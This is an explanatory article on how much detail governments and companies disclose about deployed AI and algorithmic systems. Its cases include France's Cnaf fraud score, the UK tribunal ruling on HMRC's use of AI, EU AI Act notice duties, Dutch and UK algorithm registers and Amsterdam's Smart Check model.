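# How much detail to disclose about deployed AI systems

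## What can be disclosed, and what outsiders want to check

Disclosure about a deployed AI system is what the organisation running it tells outsiders about it. This can range from a line on a form saying that software ranks the applications to the working program itself. Level of detail, or granularity, means how specific the disclosure is. Outsiders are anyone without the operator's access, such as an applicant who was ranked low, a journalist, a researcher, a rival company or someone looking for a way to break in. They want different things from the same document, which is a large part of why people argue about how much to disclose.

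Cnaf, France's national family-benefits fund, oversees local offices that pay 13.8 million households a month and use a statistical score to help choose which households to check for overpayments. For a long time, Cnaf refused to release the code of the version in use. It published the code of a new version on 15 January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement from the digital-rights group that leads a court case against the score. Cnaf also published a long explanatory note, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). Private banks and employers also have to choose how much to disclose, usually with less pressure to disclose anything.

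The main reason to disclose is accountability, because people can make an organisation answer for its decisions only if they know enough to contest them. The first concern about disclosure is gaming. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as strategic behaviour that wins people favourable decisions they do not merit, so someone who learns the criteria and then actually meets them is not gaming. The second concern is trade secrecy, that a competitor will copy what another firm paid to develop. The third is security, that an attacker will use the details to break into the system or manipulate it.

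### The model and the system around it

News reports tend to use "model" and "system" interchangeably, and so do a fair number of laws. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and screened 896 academic records. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a near-synonym and 43 of a model, with no clear boundary between the two. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). They define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that takes in inputs and passes on outputs. Under these definitions a model alone is never a system, which is also how they read the European Union's AI Act.

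A *deployed system* is the model together with the data, rules, instructions and staff procedures around it, in use on real people or cases. Cnaf's model is little more than a table of weights. Each month, Cnaf runs it over every household's file and ranks the files by score. Officers work from that list and from other information, and there is a minimum interval between two checks on the same household. These procedures all affect who gets a visit, but they aren't in the weights.

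The distinction has had legal consequences. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, over obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added around the model had drawn out the material. The distinction also matters to anyone relying on a published description, because a company that serves a language model can change its standing instructions, its filters or the documents it searches without changing the model's public name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use that term for such changes when the company does not announce them.

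### Levels of detail

The least detailed disclosure covers only the *category*, which is whether the organisation uses AI and what kind. Kinds such as fixed rules written by a person, statistical scores and language models go wrong in different ways. Some authorities publish the category in a register, a public list of their algorithms with a standard description of each. Cnaf uses a statistical score, which it computes by logistic regression.

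*Identity* is the particular model, version and supplier. Even a version's name can be confusing. Cnaf names its versions by year. The 2018 model reached the local offices in late 2019, and the 2025 model, which Cnaf also calls the 2026 model, replaced it in January 2026.

*Training details* are the data, labels and methods a developer used to make the model. Cnaf used 12,000 files that its offices had picked at random and checked by hand. The label, or what the model learned to predict, was an overpayment that totalled at least 600 euros and had lasted at least six months. 18 percent of the files had one.

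*Decision logic* is what turns an input into an output. It can be written rules, source code, the instructions that an operator gives a language model, or a trained model's parameters. Cnaf has two formulas, one with 17 variables and one with 11 for the months since it began to pre-fill people's income declarations. In a logistic regression, each factor multiplies the odds of the outcome by a fixed number, the odds ratio, and Cnaf published these numbers in a table. In the first formula, getting more than 250 euros a month of *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers, multiplies a household's odds by 2.7, and having a child over 19 at home multiplies them by 1.5. Anyone with the table can therefore calculate that a household with both has about four times the odds (2.7 × 1.5 = 4.05) of an otherwise identical household with neither. If the risk for the household with neither were 10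 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9, the risk for the household with both would be about 31 percent.

*Test results* describe how a system behaved, not what it is made of. They include error rates and the share of each group that the system flagged. Developers often put them in a model card, a short standard document on a model's intended use, test results and limits. Results can also come from an audit, a structured test by someone other than the operator or developer.

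A more detailed disclosure does not always include everything in a less detailed one, as the French case shows. Cnaf published its programs, including the weights. On which groups the score picks out, it reported only that it had examined the over- and under-representation of various populations among the highest scores and concluded that its criteria were justified. The note gives no figures by group. An internal Cnaf study of October 2025, which the plaintiffs have put before the court, does contain such figures, comparing the top 5 percent of scores with all claimants. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief and so one party's account, reports that single-parent households are overrepresented among the top scores, as are households where the claimant or partner has a non-EU nationality. It also reports that Cnaf disputes the reliability of its own study.

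Nobody could have worked those figures out from the code. The weights give the score for a household with known characteristics, but the share of non-EU households among the high scores depends on the characteristics of millions of real households, and Cnaf cannot simply publish their files. Even the most detailed disclosure of decision logic therefore leaves out figures like these, which would fit in a single line of test results.

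Other combinations are possible. An office could publish all the code for a program that sends citizens' letters to a commercial language model, but keep the model's name in a private settings file. Or it could publish only test results. Cofone and Strandburg want operators to release error rates and outcomes by group before anything about how the system works, because they argue that these figures don't help cheats or competitors.

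### Audience, timing and readability

Level of detail concerns *what* an organisation discloses. Cofone and Strandburg point out that any disclosure regime also has to settle when to disclose, to whom and on what legal grounds. People who argue about "transparency" often mix up these questions.

An organisation can disclose the same information to a small group or to the public. Cnaf gave its detailed internal study to its own ethics committee, on which some of the plaintiffs sit, well before any of it reached the public. Restricted access means deliberately showing details to chosen inspectors, under conditions, instead of publishing them.

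Disclosing the current version of a system may not help people affected by an earlier one. The code that Cnaf published in January 2026 is for the model that entered use that month. The plaintiffs had brought their case over the 2018 model, and at the end of January they still did not have its variables or weights, which they had formally requested two days before filing the brief. A family that an office investigated in 2023 can therefore read the whole new formula without learning anything certain about the one used to select them.

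Disclosures also differ in how readable they are. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about generative AI, distinguishes "visibility" (people know that AI is present and what its role is) from "accessibility" (they can understand the information and act on it). Source code is detailed, but most benefit claimants can't read it. Cnaf's annex covers the same logic in tables with a plain explanation beside most entries, which is far more useful to a claimant but slightly less exact. According to La Quadrature du Net, the note gives a higher risk to households with a student child without mentioning that the rule covers only children over 16. That condition appears only in the code.

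### What it means to check a claim

To *check* a claim is to test it against evidence that does not rest only on the operator's word. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) already discussed such "verifiable claims" in AI policy. In practice, a checker takes one claim, works out what an outsider would find if it were false, and looks at whether the disclosure contains that evidence.

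A company can publish hundreds of pages of safety material without giving outsiders a way to check a particular claim. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of nine companies that sell access to their AI models publish numerical safety results. None of the nine published anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model now answering requests is the one described in the safety documents.

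Many disclosures are also better at disproving an operator's claim than at confirming it. If an operator says that nationality plays no part in its score, and the published weights include one for nationality, the claim is false. If they include none, that supports the claim only if the published file is the one the office runs. Outsiders have to take the operator's word for that unless someone can score a real case with the published weights and compare the result with the office's score.

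### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 files. A model scores each one for the risk of an overpayment, and staff investigate the top 10 percent, which is 1,000 files. The office makes five claims about this arrangement:

1. No AI decides.
2. The model is the one that we tested.
3. We did not use nationality in training.
4. We treat like cases alike.
5. Wrongful flags fall equally on all groups.

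The claim that "no AI decides" is true in one sense as long as an officer opens each investigation, but it looks much weaker if officers always follow the ranking. In France, Cnaf and La Quadrature du Net disagree about almost exactly this. Cnaf stresses that its officers use other information and may depart from the list. La Quadrature du Net quotes minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, which record that officers check almost all files with scores in the top 1 percent. Would it be enough for the invented office to disclose that it uses a statistical score, or do outsiders need counts of how often staff skip a high-scoring file?

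The claim "The model is the one that we tested" is false if anything that matters has changed since the test. For example, an office might test a model in March and retrain it in June. An outsider would need some way to match the test report to the system now running, and the model's name may not be enough.

A list of the training variables would let outsiders check the third claim, since a nationality column would refute it. But the claim covers only the variables used in training. Cnaf removed nationality from its candidate variables at the very start, even though benefit law sets special conditions for foreign nationals that can themselves lead to overpayments. The plaintiffs report that non-EU households are still over-represented among the high scores. Both can be true, since other variables may correlate with nationality. Outsiders would need another disclosure to check for that disparity.

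To refute the claim "we treat like cases alike", an outsider needs two files that match in everything that should matter but that the office handled differently. Publishing the decision logic would not reveal every such difference. With fixed weights, identical inputs always produce identical scores, but Cnaf's officers also plan their home visits to save travel. Two households with the same score can therefore be treated differently because of where they live, even though Cnaf deliberately kept address out of the model.

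The claim about wrongful flags needs pinning down before anyone can test it. A wrongful flag here is an investigation that finds nothing wrong. Say the office's files divide like this:

| | Citizens | Foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Files with no overpayment | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Files investigated | 600 | 400 |
| Investigated, nothing wrong | 360 | 240 |

Among both citizens and foreign nationals, 60 percent of investigations turn out to be wrongful, so the office can say the two groups have equal rates. Yet among people whose files were in order, the office investigated 5 percent of the citizens and about 13 percent of the foreign nationals. Both comparisons are accurate, so the office and its critics could each honestly cite a different one.

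The office may also lack the data for the second comparison. Its staff looked into 1,000 files, so they do not know how many of the other 9,000 were in order. To estimate that, they would have to check some files at random, whatever their scores. Cnaf's offices check 6,000 files a year this way, so an agency can collect the data if it wants to. An office that has never done random checks has no such error rate to disclose.

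## Disclosing that AI is used, and what kind

A category disclosure covers only whether an organisation uses AI and what kind. It can fit in one sentence, such as "A language model drafts our refusal letters and an officer reviews them." Although this takes almost no effort to write, some organisations go to court to avoid disclosing it.

A single sentence saying that AI is used, and what kind, is often enough to work out which legal duties apply. In the European Union, a company whose customers talk to a chatbot must usually make clear to them that it is a machine, while a company that sends canned replies from a fixed list has no such duty. The sentence also helps people decide what to ask for next. They can ask for the rules if the system follows fixed rules, for the predicted outcome and error rates if it produces a statistical score, and for the name of the company that receives the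 text staff type in if it is a language model.

Answering yes or no also gives critics a claim to test, which declining to answer does not. If an authority says it uses no language model for its letters, a single invoice, log file or remark from an employee could prove it wrong.

Disclosing only the category of AI does not reveal the model's quality, its biases or who made it. Two benefits offices could truthfully state that they use a statistical score to choose files for investigation, even if one of them wrongly flags foreign nationals far more often than the other. The category also leaves out what staff ask the model to do. In *AI in HMRC*, an article for the accountancy firm Crowe, Shirley (2025) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot for two reports, one explaining why certain assets qualified for a tax treatment and the other explaining why the same assets did not. He found the two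 reports equally compelling.

### A request to the UK tax authority

In the UK, companies that do research and development (R&D) can claim tax relief, which cuts their tax bill or pays them a credit. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, checks the claims. Thomas Elsbury, who runs a business specialising in these claims, suspected that a chatbot had written some of HMRC's letters. Some claimants and advisers had shown him letters with American spellings, em dashes and arguments that did not match the facts of the claim.

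On 14 December 2023, Thomas Elsbury sent HMRC a freedom of information request about language models and generative AI in its "R&D Tax Credits Compliance Team". The resulting First-tier Tribunal ruling, *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), quotes the request in full. He asked how the team used the models, who supplied them, how HMRC protected taxpayers' data, how the models affected the team's work, which policies governed them and what HMRC planned next. Only the question about how the team used the models concerns whether it used AI and what kind. The others go further, but they make sense only if the team used a model or meant to.

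HMRC replied on 8 January 2024 that it held the information but would not release it, because doing so would prejudice tax collection. It repeated this in May after an internal review. In September, while the regulator was investigating, HMRC wrote that its response had been incorrect and that it should have refused to say whether it held anything. UK law allows this reply, known as "neither confirm nor deny", when confirming or denying would itself harm an interest that the law protects.

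The regulator, the Information Commissioner, sided with HMRC in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024). He reasoned that if HMRC confirmed that it held the information, fraudsters would look for ways around its detection measures. If HMRC denied it, they would feel safer, since there would be no such measures to get around. Ambiguity makes it harder for them to judge their chances, which the Commissioner called "a powerful deterrent". He accepted that either confirming or denying would more likely than not do harm. He did not try to establish whether HMRC held the information.

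This reasoning fits the request rather badly because it is about using a language model to catch fraud, while Elsbury had asked just as much about writing letters and justifying penalties. A fraudster who learns that a chatbot drafts HMRC's letters learns very little about which claims HMRC will check. But HMRC also gave the Commissioner more detailed arguments in confidence, so the published version may not be its best case.

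### Why the tribunal disagreed

Elsbury appealed to the First-tier Tribunal. A panel of three heard him by video on 27 June 2025 and gave its decision on 2 August. The Commissioner did not attend or send a representative.

An authority that relies on this exemption has to pass a three-part test:

1. The harm it fears must be to an interest that the exemption protects.
2. The harm must be real, and there must be a causal link between the disclosure and the harm.
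3. The authority must establish how likely the harm is, either that it "would" happen or that it "would be likely to".

Elsbury accepted that tax collection was a protected interest but disputed that answering the request would harm it. On that point, the First-tier Tribunal found that HMRC had offered submissions but no evidence. HMRC had explained how an answer might help fraudsters but hadn't shown that it would. Evidence might have included earlier cases in which fraudsters changed their claims after learning how HMRC checked them. The panel agreed with Elsbury that nobody had demonstrated a causal link, and it described the risk of more fraud as "unsubstantiated and unevidenced". It put its detailed reasons in an annex that it kept confidential for at least 35 days to protect HMRC's right to appeal, so the open part of the ruling doesn't explain what was wrong with HMRC's fuller arguments.

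The panel also found HMRC's change of position untenable. HMRC had twice told Elsbury that it held the information, and the panel compared the later refusal to forcing a genie back into its bottle.

The panel then weighed the public interest, in case it was wrong about the law. It gave a lot of weight to the harm caused by HMRC's silence. Elsbury had testified that some small firms with claims worth £5,000 to £10,000 were choosing to pay the relief back with interest because they could not face the correspondence. He also said that annual claims had dropped from between 80,000 and 90,000 to 66,000. The panel thought it plausible that discouraged honest claimants explained as much of the drop as deterred fraudsters did, but that is a guess, because the totals alone don't distinguish the two groups.

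Elsbury earns his living from these claims, and nobody was at the hearing to question his evidence. That matters particularly for the panel's finding, on the balance of probabilities, that HMRC's letters indicated the use of AI. Many people use em dashes, so their presence in a letter is weak evidence of AI use.

### What the tribunal ordered

The order gave HMRC 35 working days to state, for each part of the request, whether it had held the information. If it had, it could either supply the information or formally refuse and give its grounds. HMRC could therefore have complied without releasing anything, by going back to its original answer of January 2024 and giving its grounds.

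Many reports overstated the order. Craggs (2025), in *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*, wrote that HMRC had to disclose "whether, and if so when" it had used AI in deciding to reject claims. Shirley opens by stating that the tribunal revealed HMRC's use of AI to assess and reject claims, but the tribunal had not revealed this. He then says that AI wrote those opening paragraphs. *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used*, from Azets, another accountancy firm, is more careful and warns that the ruling does not confirm any use of AI.

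Confirming that it held information about AI would also not have told Elsbury whether HMRC used AI, which was what he most wanted to know. His request covered policies and future plans, so HMRC would have held relevant information even if its only document was a memo banning chatbots.

### Official use and actual use

HMRC eventually replied that its R&D compliance team did not use generative AI and that the technology was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters", according to Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of 'cover-up' over staff's unauthorised use of AI*. This is compatible with its January 2024 statement that it held information, since that information could have been policies and plans.

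The article also cites advisers and unnamed sources, some via the *Financial Times*, who said that individual caseworkers had used AI tools on R&D claims in 2023 and that HMRC had disciplined "a number of people" in its small business compliance directorate for using AI in correspondence. Elsbury called HMRC's answer "smoke and mirrors". HMRC repeated that it did not use the technology for R&D claims and said that a human opens, manages and decides each enquiry.

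These accounts conflict less than they seem to. *Official use* is what an organisation has approved, bought or told its staff to use. *Actual use* is what its staff and systems do with AI, with or without permission. HMRC's remark about approval concerns official use, while the sources were talking about actual use. The remark that humans decide concerns neither, since an officer can make a decision and then have a chatbot write the letter.

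Elsbury had asked about one named team, so the answer may not cover everyone in the small business directorate, where the reported discipline took place. That directorate appears to be the unit that Elsbury told the tribunal handles around 80 percent of R&D claims. The answer also covered only generative AI, which leaves open whether HMRC uses a statistical score to choose which claims to question. The argument about deterring fraudsters fits that sort of tool best.

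Contracts and policies are good evidence of official use. Actual use may leave other traces, such as network logs, disciplinary files and saved drafts, or none at all. Freedom of information law covers only information that an authority holds, so if an officer pasted a claim into a chatbot on a private phone, HMRC may have nothing to find. People who suspect unapproved use would do better to ask for disciplinary and security records than to ask how a team "uses" AI. An organisation that wants others to believe its denial could also disclose how it checked, for example by stating that it searched a year of network logs and found no visits to chatbot sites. That is a much stronger statement than saying it has not approved the use of chatbots.

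Disclosing only whether an organisation uses AI will soon be of little use. National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training* reports that HMRC's 2025 plans included Microsoft 365 Copilot for staff and internal assistants for looking up guidance. Once everyone's word processor has an assistant, "HMRC uses AI" will be true but uninformative, so a useful category disclosure has to name the task.

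The Commissioner did not appeal, according to Craggs. The closest thing to a follow-up in 2026 is a decision of 9 July, which the ICO's *HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC)* (2026) summarises. HMRC had withheld information about R&D tax credit claims under the same exemption, and the Commissioner agreed that it could. The summary does not mention AI or name the requester, so the two cases may be unrelated. The decision shows that the Commissioner can still uphold the exemption on different facts. First-tier Tribunal rulings set no binding precedent, as the law firm Linklaters points out.

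### The duty to give notice in the EU

Elsbury had to ask whether HMRC used AI. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, some people should get this information without asking. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name, so an authority that builds its own chatbot counts. Fines for companies can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

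The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act shortly before that date. It delayed only one part of Article 50, though some reports can give the impression that the whole article was delayed. Providers of generative systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video their systems produce. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the extension does not cover systems that interact directly with people.

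The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they are the fullest official interpretation so far of what counts as a proper notice. Under the guidelines, a banner that reads "You are interacting with an AI system" is enough in most cases. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI", because it doesn't show which replies come from a machine.

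The Commission also rejects "this system uses LLMs" as a notice on its own. Someone who has never heard of an LLM (a large language model) could read it and still believe that a person is writing back. The acceptable banner does not name the kind of AI, so Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI and lets the provider choose whether to say what kind.

Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious that the person is interacting with AI. The European Commission would limit this exception to cases where the average person in the likely audience has almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. It would exempt a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot on a public website. People's general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt,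 unless they are public hotlines for reporting crimes.

### Hard cases

Suppose a clerk in an EU tax office pastes a claimant's file into a chatbot, corrects the letter it drafts and mails the letter to the claimant. The claimant has no right to a notice under Article 50(1), because the European Commission counts only direct interaction with an AI system and the claimant is dealing with the clerk. Article 50(1) could protect only the clerk, who presumably already knows the chatbot is an AI. Article 50(4) requires a label on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, but only if the text is published, and private correspondence does not count as published.

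The letters that made Elsbury suspicious would therefore probably have needed no notice in the EU either, provided that an officer had properly reviewed them. The Commission warns providers that the mere possibility of human review is not enough, so if a chatbot sends its own replies, people must still get the notice even if a clerk could step in. But a letter that a clerk has read closely looks the same as one that a clerk has skimmed and sent.

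A score like Cnaf's is also outside Article 50(1), since households never interact with it. Article 26(11) may apply instead. It requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to tell those people so. High-risk uses include some in employment, education and access to essential services. But *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the 2026 amendments delayed the rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For now, the Act doesn't give people a right to know that a score selected their file, although it does give them a right to know when they are talking to a chatbot.

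The word "AI" can mislead. Say a company advertises "AI-powered" eligibility checks that are really a spreadsheet of rules typed in by its staff. Critics who believe the advertisement will waste time asking for training data that doesn't exist. Calling the spreadsheet AI also does not bring it under Article 50. The Commission excludes simple rule-based replies because they do not meet the Act's definition of an AI system, and a table of fixed rules would probably be excluded for the same reason. Another company could call a trained model an "analytics tool", so that nobody thinks to ask what data it learned from. Definitions of an AI system vary so much that either company could find one that supports its label.

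A short description of where the outputs come from avoids most of this. "Our staff wrote these rules" and "software learned these weights from 12,000 past files" are about as short as "we use AI". An outsider who reads the first would know to ask for the rules, and one who reads the second would know to ask how someone chose the files.

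## Public registers of government algorithms

Elsbury waited more than 19 months for a ruling on a request for information about one HMRC team's use of AI. A public register could make such requests unnecessary, because authorities use it to describe their algorithms before anyone asks. Amsterdam and Helsinki set up the first registers in 2019, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on a Dutch government website. The Netherlands now has a national Algorithm Register, which took over Amsterdam's in January 2025. In the UK, central government publishes records in a format called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS).

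### What an entry contains

The Dutch fields are in the interior ministry's instructions to authorities, *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (Ministerie van BZK, 2024). The British fields are in the official guidance to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). The British government has since updated the standard's template, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*.

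| | Dutch entry | UK record |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goal, effect on the public, pros and cons, alternatives | Scope, benefits, the earlier process, alternatives |
| Data | Types of data and, where possible, their sources | Each dataset's content, size, sensitive attributes and gaps |
| Human role | How staff use, check and correct the output | The same, plus staff training, number of decisions and appeals |
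| Model type | A free description, which should at least state whether the algorithm is self-learning | Type, name and version of each model |
| Supplier | Name | Name, role, and how the authority bought the tool |
| Risks | Risks and how staff manage them; names of impact assessments | Risks and remedies; a summary of each impact assessment or a link to it |
| Test results | No field | Performance figures and any comparison between groups |

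An impact assessment is a structured study of how a system could affect people's privacy or other rights, usually done before the system is put into use.

The Dutch instructions state that no field is compulsory yet, because no law requires authorities to publish, but the website rejects an entry that lacks a name, a short description, an organisation, a status, contact details or a publication category (high-risk AI system, impactful algorithm or other algorithm). The site accepts an entry with nothing on the data, the human role, the technical workings or the risks, and shows readers "Field not filled in" for each. Other fields, including the link to the source code and the explanation of why an authority skipped an impact assessment, disappear when they are empty.

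A Dutch authority could put error rates in the technical field, which holds up to 5,000 characters, but nothing prompts it to. The British format does include performance. Its guidance gives the example of a fictional council that uses a model to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. The council measures whether children's chances of getting a preferred school depend on their sex or religion, and reconfigures the model if its score for equal treatment falls below 0.85. But the guidance lets each team choose its own measures, so the invented benefits office in the first section could report only the comparison in which citizens and foreign nationals came out equal.

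Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. That is not much time to spend on a system that scores thousands of people, though collecting the information from a supplier can take much longer.

### What authorities may leave out

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out which British government tools need a record. Ministries, other departments such as HMRC, and public bodies that deal with the public must publish one for any tool, in a pilot or in full use, that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. This includes a score that helps to decide who gets a benefit. The policy excludes a civil servant's occasional use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings, and a tool that generates emails and financial reports. A chatbot that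 drafted HMRC's letters might therefore never have appeared in the register, unless it also influenced the decisions in them.

For tools that are in scope, the exemptions follow freedom of information law. The authority imagines that someone has requested a full internal version of the record. It publishes what it would have released, and removes the rest or makes it less specific. If it would have refused to confirm or deny that the tool exists, it publishes no record. The register can therefore lead to the kind of dispute that Elsbury had with HMRC, except that people outside the authority may not know there is anything to dispute.

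Complete silence should be unusual. More often an authority will withhold part of a record, for one of these reasons:

- **Gaming.** Someone who knows which data a fraud check uses might change their behaviour to avoid triggering it. The authority can describe the type of data without naming each source.
- **Security.** The authority can leave out details of the system's architecture that would help an attacker. The guidance adds that obscurity is a weak defence, and that a tool put at risk by an ATRS record very probably has faults that need fixing anyway.
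- **Commercial interests.** The policy asks authorities to use this exemption with care, and to tell suppliers during procurement that they will have to accept publication.

An authority that withholds a whole field should mark it "EXEMPT" and give a general reason. If it only makes an answer vaguer, a note is optional. Without one, a reader who finds "data from other government departments" in a record can't tell whether the writer was protecting a fraud check or wrote the entry hastily.

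The Dutch format has no such marker. The Dutch government argued for a law-enforcement exemption in a note on Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's publications site, saying that publishing a model used in a live investigation could show criminals how the police work. The exemption did not yet exist, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, because the government was still drafting a legal basis for the register. Since authorities have no legal duty to publish, they can leave out any tool they choose. They also need not list algorithms that are still in development or no longer in use.

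### How complete the registers are

The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025. Just over half of the June entries (757) were in the "other" category, 653 were impactful algorithms and 41 were high-risk AI systems. The dashboard also listed 513 affiliated organisations, some of which had published nothing. In April, Digital Government had reported over 1,300 entries and a target of 1,600 for 2026.

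These numbers probably depend more on how diligent each authority is than on how many algorithms it uses. In June the small town of Asten had 13 entries, the nearby city of Eindhoven had 6, and Maastricht had none.

The UK had published 125 records when *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, appeared in 2026. The government had kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that its departments had identified by March of that year. The promise excluded the public bodies attached to departments and any tool that a department had overlooked. The Dutch total is about ten times as large, but it includes municipalities and many minor algorithms, so the two totals don't show how much more open the Netherlands is.

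Measuring a register's coverage requires an independent count of the algorithms in use. Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), a campaign group's critique, put coverage at only 2 percent after two years. That figure depends on an estimate of the total number of algorithms, which a complete register would provide.

Some omissions come to light in other ways. Since 2022, the Dutch benefits agency Dienst Toeslagen has used an algorithm called *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of whom the agency had found through the algorithm. In May 2025 the national Court of Audit reported serious flaws, including that staff who investigate abuse could read helpers' notes on their conversations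 with parents. The agency still uses the algorithm and has not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which relays reporting by the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. The lack of an entry in the register therefore does not show that an agency has no algorithm.

### How good the entries are

The best evidence on quality comes from the Auditdienst Rijk, central government's own audit service, which compared 37 entries by ten national organisations with the publication standard. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the organisations nearly always completed the administrative fields properly, but most of the substantive fields departed from the standard. Two thirds of the entries left the impact assessment field blank, and outsiders could not follow a third of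 all entries. The sample is small and includes no municipalities, but Bagchi (2025) also found assessments missing or thin in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a study of the ten largest Dutch municipalities for the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom.

The auditors found almost nothing but advantages listed in the field where authorities should weigh the pros and cons. The ministry may be partly to blame. Its model answer for the field, about an algorithm for traffic lights, lists smoother traffic as a benefit and describes the alternative as slower, but includes no drawbacks.

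Software that authorities buy is a particular problem. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering it, and it was sometimes unclear whether the developer or the user should do so. Even when an authority does register a purchased tool, the entry may contain very little. An Algorithm Register entry for a benefits tool from the supplier Centric leaves the data field blank, gives the technical design as "Decision trees" and states that there are "no foreseen risks" in using them. An entry for another Centric tool also leaves the data field blank and uses nearly the same sentences. Centric had issued a guide in 2023 to make registration easy for every municipality, so the wording, including the statement about risks, may well come from the company that sells the product.

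Much less is known about who reads the registers. The Dutch dashboard counts organisations and entries, but not readers. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), an interview study of actual and potential users commissioned by the interior ministry, found that they most wanted fewer empty or badly completed fields. In the UK, Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, a page on the government's digital roadmap, lists a March 2026 evaluation of how well ATRS records increase public understanding and trust. The item mentions "insights" for future reporting but gives no results, so it isn't evidence for or against such an effect.

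### Statements in Australia and the EU database

Australia requires many of its national departments and agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI. The February 2026 study *AI transparency in practice* tested whether people could find these statements. The researchers first ran simple web searches, as a member of the public might, and then worked through official lists of agencies. They collected 110 statements but concluded that these were harder to find than they should be. Very few agencies provided the direct link that the government recommends. A central register avoids this problem for the entries it contains.

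The EU is also adding a database. *Dutch Algoritmeregister*, a guide by the software vendor Hermiq, notes that Article 49(3) of the AI Act requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, authorities must summarise the findings of their impact assessments, whereas an entry in the Dutch register need only name the assessments. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

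The database will probably contain little about government systems for some time, because the 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. Monterie (2026) reports in *AP waarschuwt* that the duty to assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it applies from the same month. Until then, many of the findings that authorities would have to summarise may not exist.

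### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. Its entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, is relatively full. In the site's automatic English translation, the entry explains the model's purpose, lists the kinds of data used and describes how two employees examine a flagged application before a third decides. It also names three assessments and links to one of them.

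The entry also says that the city analysed the model for bias. It reports that the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now", meaning than the existing process does. According to the entry, this holds for nearly every sensitive trait, including nationality, age and where someone was born, but it gives no figures. The field for pros and cons lists three advantages and no disadvantages, and the technical field repeats those advantages instead of naming the type of model. The status is "out of use" and the end date is September 2023, but the text still says that the city will decide what to do after the pilot. The entry was last changed on 10 September 2025.

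Journalists at Lighthouse Reports requested Amsterdam's documents, code and data on its welfare fraud model in 2023, while the city was still developing it. The city handed over the documents and code at once. For comparison, Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what they found.

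Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model in which people can see how much each variable adds to a score. It used 15 variables, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background, and it flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on past investigations. In more than half of those, staff had labelled the application as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

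To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. These are the journalists' figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongful flags, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
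| Wrongful flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongful flags, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

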